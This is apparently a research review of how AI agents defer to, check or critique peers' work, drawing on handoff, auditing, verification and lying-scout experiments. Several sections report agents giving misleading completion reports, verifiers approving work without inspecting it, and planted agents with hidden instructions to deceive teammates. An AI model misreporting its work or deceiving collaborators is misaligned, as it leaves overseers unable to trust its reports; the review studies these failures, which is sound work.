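A reviewer might flag 70% of flawed documents and 30% of sound ones, but flag 50% of the flawed ones and 15% of the sound ones when the same texts carry a peer's name. The name may make flaws harder for the reviewer to recognise, or the reviewer may recognise them just as well but require stronger grounds before objecting to a peer.

Signal detection theory can tell these apart. It assumes that each text arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer, which flags every text above a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for flawed texts and for sound ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the threshold lies midway between the two averages and positive when the reviewer is reluctant to flag anything. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

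d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here H is the share of flawed texts the reviewer flags, F is the share of sound texts it flags, and z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of the standard normal distribution falls. For the documents, d′ = 0.52 + 0.52, or about 1.05. For the peer proposals, d′ = 0 + 1.04 = 1.04.

| Texts | Flawed texts flagged | Sound texts flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
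| Documents | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Peer proposals | 50% | 15% | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Peer proposals, if the reviewer were blinder to flaws | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |

The reviewer distinguishes flawed from sound texts about equally well whether they are labeled as a peer's or as outside content, so its lower critique rate for peers reflects reluctance to criticize rather than failure to notice flaws. The third row shows the pattern we would expect if the reviewer were failing to notice them.

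A higher threshold for objecting to peers can be sensible. If 10 texts in 100 are flawed, the reviewer makes 30 mistakes with its threshold for documents (3 missed flaws and 27 false objections) and about 19 with its threshold for peers (5 missed flaws and 13.5 false objections). If 50 are flawed, it makes 30 mistakes with the document threshold and 32.5 with the peer threshold. An agent that expects its peers' work to be mostly sound therefore has some reason to object less readily, at least when a missed flaw is no worse than a false objection.

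Measuring sensitivity (d′) takes a lot of data. With 100 flawed and 100 sound texts under each label, the margin of error would be about 0.53 for the difference in d′ and 0.27 for the difference in threshold (c). At that size, the experiment would detect the reviewer's change of threshold but could miss a fairly large change in sensitivity. *The More the Better?* (2026) used d′ to compare how well a single agent and a team found planted defects in financial memos. For three models, the team's d′ minus the single agent's ranged from −0.09 to +0.01, and the narrowest of the three confidence intervals ran from −0.15 to 0.17.

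Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that reviewers became more suspicious when an AI assistant described the checks it claimed to have made. Five models reviewed the assistant's restaurant recommendations, half of which were flawed, and the researchers varied the length of the description. Without one, reviewers rejected 99% of the flawed recommendations and 39% of the sound ones. With the most elaborate one, they rejected 100% and 60%, and their threshold for rejection (c) fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The effect appeared mainly in the three open-weight models and was much smaller in the two Claude Opus models.

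The reviewers' d′ stayed between 2.25 and 2.68, but this is weaker evidence that their sensitivity was constant than it seems. When reviewers catch every flaw, z(H) is infinite, so researchers have to apply a correction that depends on the number of trials. Testing reviewers on flaws they sometimes miss would give a better estimate of sensitivity.

### A wrong draft under different labels

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested source labels in a handoff, where one agent drafts an answer and a second agent, the receiver, gives the final one. The receiver has its own evidence, such as the passages that contain the answer. The researchers compared the answers it gave when it saw the draft with those it gave when the draft was hidden.

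The experiments used five benchmarks: BIRD (database queries), DROP (reading comprehension), and HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue (questions that require combining facts from several passages). The five receivers were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts in the main experiment.

Across all benchmarks, receivers could solve an item alone in 2,667 cases, meaning they were right in at least two of three runs with the evidence and no draft. When they saw the draft, they gave a wrong answer in 297 of these cases (11.1%). The highest rate was 32%, for Kimi on database queries. These rates include cases in which the draft was right, so they understate the risk from a wrong draft.

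Drafts also corrected mistakes. With DROP excluded, receivers that saw the draft correctly answered 202 of the 966 items they would have got wrong without it (21%), but missed 274 of the 2,184 they would have got right (13%). The net effect depended on the receiver. GPT-4o-mini gained 74 right answers and lost 43, while Qwen3.6-Plus, which was much more accurate without drafts, gained 17 and lost 51.

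Receivers that went wrong usually copied the draft's mistake, giving the same wrong answer in 77 of 82 audited cases (94%). However, the audit covered only question answering, not database queries, where every receiver's override rate was highest.

In another test, the researchers kept a correct draft's reasoning but changed its final answer and at most one sentence that stated the conclusion. With the edited draft, GPT-4o-mini got 12 of the 48 MuSiQue questions it had answered correctly with the original draft wrong. DeepSeek did so on 13 of 51, and Kimi on 3 of 49. On database queries, the edit changed 1 of 113 answers across the three models.

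Gong and colleagues tested whether receivers were deferring to a teammate by varying only the description of the draft's source. They used HotpotQA questions for which the receiver's answer was right and the draft's was wrong. The table shows the percentage of the receiver's answers that became wrong.

| Source label | GPT-4o-mini (n = 64) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (n = 64) | Kimi K2.6 (n = 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
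| No draft shown | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Teammate | 26.6 | 15.6 | 4.3 |
| Unverified tool | 25.0 | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| No source given | 28.1 | 15.6 | 8.6 |
| Teammate, but evidence takes precedence | 25.0 | 10.9 | 5.7 |

GPT-4o-mini did not seem especially lenient to teammates. It made 17 harmful flips when the draft was labeled as a teammate's, 16 when it was labeled as an unverified tool's and 18 when it had no label. Seeing the draft raised the rate by about 25 percentage points, while changing the label from tool to teammate raised it by only 1.6 points, or one question.

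The sample is too small to rule out a small effect. With a separate set of 64 questions for each label, the margin of error on the difference between the "teammate" and "tool" labels would have been about 15 points. The researchers used the same questions for every label, which makes the comparison more precise, and most of the equivalence tests for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek put the differences between labels within 5 points. These results rule out a label doubling GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful flips, but not raising it by a tenth. Kimi made only three to six harmful flips under each label, which is too few to conclude much.

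The label test also used only wrong drafts, so it measures how often receivers reject wrong drafts from each source but not how often they reject correct ones. Receivers could reject a tool's correct drafts more often than a teammate's, and this test wouldn't detect it.

Some of the receivers' written reasoning does look social. In one case, DeepSeek was asked which of two directors was from the US. It wrote that its teammate "oddly picks" one of them, then adopted that answer "for consistency". But DeepSeek made just as many harmful flips when the draft had no source label, so a phrase like this may describe a choice the model would have made anyway.

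### The same content from other sources

Guerra and colleagues found that attributing other answers to named people, instead of repeating them without names, slightly lowered the rated quality of the final answers from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale. When the judges had no answer key, they rated answers known to be right 1.59 points higher than those known to be wrong, so the drop was about 5–9% of that gap.

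Agents that trust named people more should give better answers when those people are right and worse ones when they are wrong. The estimate doesn't separate these cases, so lower quality is not necessarily a sign of deference.

Guerra and colleagues also found that judges rated identical answers differently when they could see what the peers had said. On one benchmark, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when all the peers were right and lower ratings when all were wrong, while GPT-4o and three other judges did the reverse. A model that scores how strictly agents treat their peers should therefore not see which texts came from peers.

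In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave newer models false results from three sources: a web search, a program that runs code, and a sub-agent that summarises documents. They replaced one main claim in the sub-agent's summaries with a false one, and 14 models repeated the false claim in 40.1% of cases on average. With six of the models, they also presented the same false content as information from the user or as background context. The table shows the percentage of cases in which these six models adopted it.

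| False content | From the tool or sub-agent | From the user | As background context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Sub-agent's summary | 39.0 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Calculation | 40.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

Models repeated the sub-agent's false claims about equally often no matter where the summary seemed to come from. This is good evidence that models don't treat another agent's report more leniently, although a sub-agent that answers requests is more like a tool than a peer.

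The source mattered a great deal for calculations. A code executor is normally more reliable than a model's own arithmetic, so models may have been right to trust it over a number supplied by a user. Yang and colleagues caution that the conditions also differed in the available tools and the structure of the conversation.

In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code assigned to an item and let it abstain. The conversation contained an unsupported claim about the code. In the first experiment, Claude adopted a wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a tool result, and in 0 of 22 when it appeared in one of Claude's own earlier messages. In a repeat four days later, the figures were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24 (p = 0.005).

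In a third experiment, plain text was as effective as a tool result once the task presented it as a record, despite the apparently strong evidence above that tool results carry more authority. The user announced two records in advance, one from a tool and one in plain text, and told Claude to inspect both. Claude adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result stated it and in 60 of 60 when the plain text did. Neither rate had room to rise much further, so this doesn't show that the two are equivalent in general.

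Claude also had no way to know that the code was wrong, so adopting it may have been sensible. In another version, the tool result came with notes that nobody had checked it, and Claude still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. Bronder also ran trials in which the record's code was correct, and Claude couldn't tell these from the others, so the warning's effect should be judged over both kinds of trial. Adoption fell from 25 of 36 trials without the notes to 18 of 36 with them. The warning may have helped a little, although a difference of this size could be due to chance.

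### Labels that indicate reliability or authorship

Other experiments found that source labels matter more. Shapira and colleagues tested two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra). They took exam questions the models had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. They followed the user more often than they followed a neutral third party. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better accuracy record.

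To test whether models were trying to please the user, Shapira and colleagues told them either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same influence in both cases. In an experiment by Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues, by contrast, agents with an obligation to a sponsor often said one thing publicly and another privately. When models have no obligation to the person stating a belief, they seem to treat the belief mainly as evidence.

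The source may have mattered more here than in the label test by Gong and colleagues because the claims were bare assertions. A model that reads only "the answer is C" has little to judge it by except who said it, whereas a worked draft contains reasons. The web search results in the experiment by Yang and colleagues support this explanation. They contained whole passages, and labeling their reliability made little difference to the models, which adopted false answers in 74.9% of cases when the label was "High" and 70.3% when it was "Low".

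Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured smaller changes in the preferences of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They calculated each model's odds for a peer's answer over its own in debates where the peer disagreed with the model's earlier answer.

For Qwen, showing only the peer's final answer multiplied these odds by 1.8, and showing only the peer's reasoning multiplied them by 3.7. On a log scale, reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect, compared with 60% for Gemma. However, the "reasoning only" version removed only the final-answer line. A solution's conclusion is usually clear before that line, so some of the reasoning effect probably came from the answer.

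The researchers then swapped two texts in the prompt, presenting the peer's response as the agent's own previous opinion and the agent's opinion as the peer's. Labelling a text as the agent's own multiplied the odds of the answer it supported by 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Changing the order of the texts had almost no effect. These models therefore apply a double standard against peers, giving a peer's text less weight than the same text labelled as their own.

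Studies of models as judges have produced mixed results on whether labeling a text's author changes how strictly it is judged. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave comparable selections about 4.9 points when they were labeled as the judge's own and 4.5 when they were labeled as another's, regardless of who had made them. But Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models were more lenient toward code and actions that appeared in their own earlier turn of the conversation, and that merely stating that the model had produced them did not have this effect. Where a text appears may therefore matter more than how the prompt labels its author, at least when models monitor actions.

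Batra and colleagues also compared the effects of a peer's stated track record and its stated status. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds that the model gave the peer's answer by 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Changing the peer from an ordinary member of the public to a tenured professor multiplied the odds by only 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Like the models Shapira and colleagues tested, these responded most to information about how often a source is right. The word "teammate" gives no such information, which may be why it had so little effect on GPT-4o-mini.

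### A social double standard or too much trust in general?

Agents seem to adopt peers' answers because they give too much weight to any answer in front of them. The evidence fits this better than the idea that they hold peers to a lower standard than other sources, perhaps because they have learned to be agreeable in conversation. Agents copied wrong drafts from tools, and wrong drafts with no stated source, about as often as those from teammates. They also repeated a sub-agent's false claims just as readily when the summary seemed to come from the user. Hu and Qu found the same with repeated answers that had no speaker attached.

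Shapira and colleagues identified a small set of weights that support sycophancy in open-weight models and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept other information, including corrections from reliable sources. This is some evidence that deference to users shares a mechanism with accepting information in general, rather than being a separate social habit.

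Agents can also be reluctant to object to false information when it comes from a tool rather than a peer. Yang and colleagues examined Qwen3-235B's reasoning in cases where it had reported a false calculation from the code executor. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96% of these cases and the correct value in 64%. Yet across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a false search result or calculation included a warning to the user.

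However, models don't trust everything in their context. They adopted only 1.8% of the false calculations attributed to a user, and Claude ignored its own unsupported assertion about the colour code. Models seem to give too much weight to text that looks like a finished answer or a retrieved record, and to adjust this weight when a label indicates how reliable the source is.

There could still be a modest social effect. Users had more influence than third parties in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, and named people had a small effect in the one by Guerra and colleagues. But labeling the source as another model may reduce its influence. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) found that four models followed answers attributed to human experts more than the same kind of answers attributed to other language models, even when the experts were wrong.

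Asking models whom they trust won't settle the question, because their answers can differ from their choices. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models said they trusted human experts more than algorithms. But when they had to bet on one after seeing how both had performed, they chose the algorithm more often, even when the human had done better. The models included GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3 and Claude 3, so newer ones may be more consistent.

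### Written criticism of open-ended proposals

Most of these experiments measure whether an agent adopts an answer. But agents that work together often have to respond to a research plan or a design, where there is no single answer to copy and the useful response is a written objection. A few studies have examined what models write or how they rate open-ended work, but they don't test how agents critique a peer's proposal.

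*The human-authorship halo* (2025) provides the closest evidence on how models judge the writing itself. Fourteen models compared literary passages and explained their choices, once with correct labels and once with the human and AI labels swapped. In 5,846 cases, the same model discussed the same two passages under both sets of labels. Models praised a feature of dialect as "authentic" when it was labelled as human writing and criticised it as "exaggerated" when it was labelled as AI writing.

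A source label can change the content of written criticism, and in this study an AI label made it harsher. If this carries over to teamwork, agents might criticise each other's proposals more than a human's. But the models were judging literary style, with no planted flaws to find, so the study can't distinguish a change in their sensitivity to flaws from a change in their threshold for criticising. They were also judging strangers' work rather than responding to a colleague.

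An agent's judgment can also depend on which model the label names. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude evaluated blog posts with true, false or no author labels. The label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post. Researchers who use only one name for the peer could therefore mistake a bias for or against that name for a general attitude to peers.

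Researchers would also need to read the objections, not just count them. Chen and colleagues classified reviewers' reasons for rejecting sound recommendations. When the customer reviews used as evidence didn't name the restaurant, about 60% of these reasons were that the reviewer couldn't tell which restaurant the evidence described. Adding the name to each review eliminated this complaint. If researchers presented a peer's evidence less clearly than a document's, the peer could receive more objections for reasons unrelated to who wrote the proposal.

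The reasons an agent gives for its decision about a peer's proposal may not explain that decision. Batra and colleagues took agents that changed their answer in a debate and made them answer before they had written any reasoning. For Qwen, 65% already gave the answer they would later argue for, compared with 22% of those that changed their answer while reconsidering alone. Much of what an agent writes about a peer's proposal may therefore justify a verdict it had already reached when it read the proposal.

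None of these studies tests this question directly. A direct test would present the same open-ended proposal as a peer's work and as an outside document, in sound and flawed versions, and count the specific objections to each. The results on copied answers are a poor substitute, because an agent can reject an answer just by giving a different one, but to criticise a proposal it has to tell a peer who will read the message and may reply. Agents could trust both sources equally and still be more reluctant to tell a peer that it is wrong.

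## Do agents check a colleague's work before relying on it?

An agent that is reluctant to contradict a peer can still check the peer's work. Suppose a peer reports that it has fixed a bug and that all 40 tests pass. If one agent replies, "We should double-check that," but builds on the fix anyway, while another reruns the tests without comment, only the second has verified the claim. Verifying a claim means getting evidence about it from somewhere other than the claim itself, such as by opening the file, rerunning the test or following a citation to its source. These checks can be found in a log of the agent's actions but are missed by a count of its objections, so an agent with a critique rate of zero may still be checking everything.

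### How much there is to catch

Agents often misreport their own work. In the scenarios tested in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

Checks can catch many of these errors. In *Scrouting* (2026), coding agents handed bugs to other agents for fixing, and in 249 of the 266 handoffs they claimed to include a way to reproduce the bug. A program that replayed these claims confirmed only 50 (20%). In an experiment in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), accepting agents' own reports that they had finished led to 21 false completions in 56 runs, while checking the state of the system at the time of the report led to 1 in 56.

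However, the check has to test the claim itself. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to a branch that the requested pull request didn't use, and reported "Done". A colleague that reran the tests would not have found this mistake.

### Measuring trust by what an agent pays

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) makes agents pay to check a teammate's work, because they may check out of habit if checking is free. Four agents each know the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team escapes when one agent submits all four correct answers. An agent can't see its teammates' answers, but it can pay one of its four coins to see a puzzle and solve it independently. A wrong submission eliminates the agent that made it. If nobody submits in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random.

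Three of the agents are copies of the tested model, and the fourth is a script whose reliability Chen controls. Because some models are more cautious than others, Chen compares each model with a version of itself that remembers nothing from earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
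| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when the partner was always right, which is sensible. After one early failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as often as it did without memory, while Sonnet checked no more than it had with a perfect partner. Two failures in the middle of the series, however, raised Sonnet's rate to 2.9.

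These counts include checks on the other copies of the model, so they measure trust in the whole team as well as in the scripted partner. They may also exaggerate the change in trust, because agents have fewer chances to check in a shorter game, and one Opus agent observed that everyone was escaping in a single round.

Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most but survived least often, so constant checking did not make agents safer. 99% of its deaths came in rounds when nobody submitted an answer.

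### An auditor that reads only reports

Sometimes an agent can't inspect the work and has to judge it from what colleagues wrote. Arslan tested this with a simulated supply chain of six steps, such as manufacture and freight. An agent at each step filed a report, and an auditor, Qwen3-30B, had to use the reports and the initial documentation to identify the step where a planted defect had entered. Each report that raised an alarm included the agent's observations and usually the step it suspected.

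When GPT-4.1 Mini ran the chain, the auditor named the right step in 26.0% of cases from the reports and 63.9% from the raw documentation. It did worst when no agent had suspected the right step, naming it in 4.1% of cases from the reports and 60.3% from the raw documentation.

To find out why, Arslan deleted the clause that named the suspected step and left the observations unchanged. The auditor's accuracy in those cases rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. So the reports had often contained enough evidence to find the right step, but the auditor had followed its colleagues' conclusion instead. When the agents had suspected the right step, deleting the clause lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

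At these rates, the clause does more harm than good when the agents' suspicions are wrong more than about 26% of the time (14.7 / (14.7 + 41.2)). GPT-4.1 Mini's suspicions were wrong about 60% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's about 27%. In Claude Haiku 4.5's chains, the gains and losses from deleting the clause nearly cancelled out.

Arslan concludes that the auditor relays allegations more than it checks them. When an agent raised a false alarm about a sound shipment, the auditor blamed an innocent party 34.4% of the time in GPT-4.1 Mini's chains and 62.6% in Haiku's. It made no allegations about 7,996 sound shipments when every agent had stayed silent. Arslan takes this as evidence that the auditor almost never raises a problem itself, but a perfect auditor would also have made no allegations, because these shipments had no problems. A better test would use defective shipments that every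 agent had stayed silent about.

### Claims that lose their source in a handoff

Five web pages that all repeat one anonymous guess provide no more evidence than the guess. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether models notice this in *LaunderBench*. They wrote 100 sets of pages about invented subjects, with each set repeating a claim that traced back to one weak source, and counted how often a model presented the claim as established. GPT-4o-mini did so in 96% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 62% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29%. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did, although they accepted 79–96% of matched claims that had independent sources.

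But a model could do well on this test just by noticing that the original page sounded unreliable. In a second test, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and varied only which pages cited which. The table shows how many of 100 claims each model presented as established.

| Model | One shared source | Two independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
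| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only the first three clearly used the citations. Sonnet probably got its perfect score on the first test by recognising a weak source from its wording, which wouldn't help when a colleague has rewritten a guess in confident prose.

Jiao and colleagues also tested a handoff, in which a model reads the pages, writes a briefing, and then answers from the briefing without the pages. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the weak sourcing in 97 of 100 cases. But its briefings didn't include that judgement, and 76 of the answers it wrote from them presented the claim as established. The number fell to 3 when the briefing came with GPT-4o's own verdict on the sourcing as a separate field.

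A separate field describing a claim's sourcing preserves the first agent's check but doesn't add a second one. When the field was correct, four older OpenAI models presented none of 400 weakly sourced claims as established. When a less reliable model had filled it in wrongly, they presented the claim as established in 159 of 164 cases. They couldn't have caught these errors, because they never saw the source pages.

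### Looking at the evidence and still going along

In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, act as judges, conference chairs and committee chairs. Each agent received its subordinates' material and the files needed to check it. In the median run, the agent opened every file in the case folder.

Language-model judges ruled on real US Supreme Court cases in which one side's lawyer misstated a procedural fact, such as how a lower court had ruled. Only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings repeated the error. The judges could have checked the claim against the record, but they may instead have remembered the case or not mentioned that fact. They explicitly corrected the error in 9% of rulings without a reminder of their duties and in 25% with one.

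The models acting as conference chairs had a full paper, three vague reviews that opposed the conference's real decision, and one detailed review that supported it. They sided with the vague majority in 48% of cases, ranging from 20% for Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. When the same models read only the paper, they disagreed with the real decision 31% of the time. The reviews therefore increased disagreement with the real decision by about 17 percentage points on average, but did not increase it for Opus 5.

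The committee chairs reported claims from witnesses who had attached two limitations to them, such as a small sample. Without a reminder, the chairs omitted both limitations from 47% of the claims they cited. The differences between models are more reliable than this overall rate, because three human readers disagreed widely about which claims were missing their limitations.

Agents can also find the right answer and then abandon it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge whether another agent has completed a task and can run code and query databases to check. When a false note said that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, the judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been transferred but still failed the work.

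A second model classified the reasons for these reversals and found that in 67–75% of those by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The effect may be smaller between peers, since in a related test on Sonnet 4.6, claims from an expert influenced the judge most and claims from an earlier model judge influenced it least.

In other cases agents don't look at all. In *TeamBench*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), one agent wrote code and another, the verifier, approved or rejected it. When verifiers gave a verdict, they approved 49% of the submissions that failed an automatic grader. The rate was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. Haiku typically erred by approving work without inspecting the evidence, and Gemini by repeating the coder's claim that the work was complete. In a separate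 experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, teams scored 5.5 points higher without a verifier.

Agents sometimes leave a file unopened for reasons other than trust in a colleague. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) describes agents that ran a simulator and received only a table of contents for its report. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42–60% of runs and relied on their own output files, which contained the same value. Researchers would need to show that an agent opens the same file more often when no colleague has vouched for its contents before attributing an unopened file to deference.

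### Colleagues that lie

An agent that can't inspect the world directly can still compare its colleagues' reports. Anthropic tested this with a listener that made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

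Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. Suppose the north route takes 30 minutes and the south route takes 35, and three scouts report 30, 30 and 60 minutes for the north. "Trust everyone" averages these to get 40 minutes, so it wrongly goes south. "Learn who lies" ignores the third scout, goes north, and keeps ignoring that scout in later decisions.

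As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62. Mythos 5 doesn't seem to be simply more suspicious, because it also did best on Anthropic's hidden-profile task, where agents have to believe a colleague's unsupported report. But the lying-scout test scores only decisions, so it doesn't show whether a listener that chose badly missed the contradictions or noticed them and kept trusting the scout.

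The weaker models may have been able to identify the liar if asked, but Anthropic's listeners had to think of comparing the scouts themselves. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models, given a record of past interactions, named the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions.

### Noticing a faulty teammate

Agents that work side by side can check a teammate's words against its actions. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had four copies of GPT-5.4-mini make soup together in a video game over 720 episodes. In most episodes, one of them had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time. The others could see its moves and chat messages. The table shows the share of episodes in which a teammate addressed a correction to the faulty agent, and the share in which the same message also described what was wrong.

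| Type of misbehaviour | Correction addressed to the agent | Same message describes the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Promises one thing and does another | 90% | 61% |
| Takes over teammates' jobs | 88% | 54% |
| Leaves ingredients in inconvenient places | 97% | 31% |

The first column probably overstates how often teams noticed that an agent was at fault. It includes requests such as "Player 2, bring the tomato slice to the board now", which agents might also make to a competent teammate. Counting the same kinds of messages in fault-free teams would show how many are routine.

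Heo and colleagues argue that teams recover when a message both names the faulty agent and explains the problem. Teams recovered best from broken promises, where such messages were most common, and hardly at all from misplaced ingredients. But the faulty agent's behaviour could not change, so its teammates could only reorganise their own work. Broken promises are easier to work around, so the messages may not have caused the recovery.

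Telling agents to identify who was causing each problem helped teams whose faulty agent misplaced ingredients, raising their output from 2.7 soups to 4.8. It also reduced the output of fault-free teams from 8.0 soups to 5.0, because agents mistook ordinary delays for a teammate's failure. The size of this drop is uncertain, because teams with either of the other two kinds of faulty agent made 6.5 soups under the same instruction, and it is hard to see why they should outperform teams with no faulty agent.

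### Do newer models check more?

Newer models are better at using contradictions and citations they have already been given. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 distinguished shared sources from independent ones, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini did not. Anthropic also found that its newer models were harder for a lying scout to mislead. Progress is uneven, since Sonnet 4.6 made little use of citations.

The evidence of progress is weaker when a colleague has already stated a conclusion. Arslan repeated part of the audit with two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5. When GPT-4.1 Mini's agents had suspected the wrong step, GPT-5 found the right one in only 5.0% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 13.5%. Without the agents' suspicions, Sonnet 5 reached 52.5%, but GPT-5 reached only 28.1%, less than the much smaller Qwen3-30B in the main experiment.

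Checking a colleague's work is worthwhile only if the result could change what the agent does, so more checking isn't always better. If a report has a 5% chance of containing an error that would cost $100, a perfect check is worth at most $5, and nothing if the agent would have to use the report anyway. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven recent models on 324 scenarios that specified how partners behave and what each action costs, so the best choice could be calculated exactly.

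GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, compared with 74.7% for GPT-6 Luna and 62.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. In 32 scenarios where no test was worth its price, Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. In practice, an agent also has to make its own estimates of the risk and the cost, so even Sol might do worse.

Nobody seems to have compared how often successive generations of a model open a colleague's files or rerun its tests during longer tasks. Some developers now train models with instructions to check a colleague's work. The prompts used to train *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, tell an agent to verify the important details in a subagent's report before relying on them. To learn whether such training makes models check without being told to, researchers would have to test them without the instruction and count the checks.

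## Which peers do agents defer to most?

An agent that can't check everything its peers tell it has to decide which of them to rely on. It might go by how many peers agree, how expert one of them sounds, or how often one has agreed with it before. A cue like this is worth following only if it correlates with being right. An agent should yield more readily to peers called "experts" if they are right 90% of the time and other peers 60%, but it should ignore the title if it was assigned at random. Most experiments on these cues use peers that are wrong by design, or right no more often when the cue is present. These experiments measure how strongly a cue influences an agent, but they provide less evidence about whether following it would help the agent in ordinary work.

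### The number of opponents

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent answered multiple-choice questions after reading answers and reasons from five peers. Some peers were opponents with hidden instructions to argue for the same wrong answer, and the rest answered honestly. In the main experiment, all six agents were copies of one model. The table shows the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions that the deciding agent got right, averaged over all subjects.

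| Model | Alone | No opponents | 2 opponents | 3 opponents | 5 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 48.8 | 25.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 54.9 | 57.9 | 53.9 | 39.4 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.4 | 46.6 | 45.2 | 31.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.1 | 46.4 | 44.3 | 38.6 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.1 | 41.6 | 37.2 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.1 | 39.1 | 36.4 | 29.9 | 22.1 |

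Two peers arguing for the wrong answer lowered accuracy only slightly. A third, which gave the wrong answer a majority among the five peers, lowered it by another 6 to 15 percentage points. Even then, GPT-4o was right 48.8% of the time, so agents were not simply adopting the majority answer. Following a majority can also help, since reading the answers of five honest peers raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 5 points.

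The design probably exaggerates majority pressure. Each extra opponent replaces an honest peer, so the agent loses support as opposition grows. The prompt also encourages the agent to follow its peers by asking for a choice "based on the responses generated by other agents".

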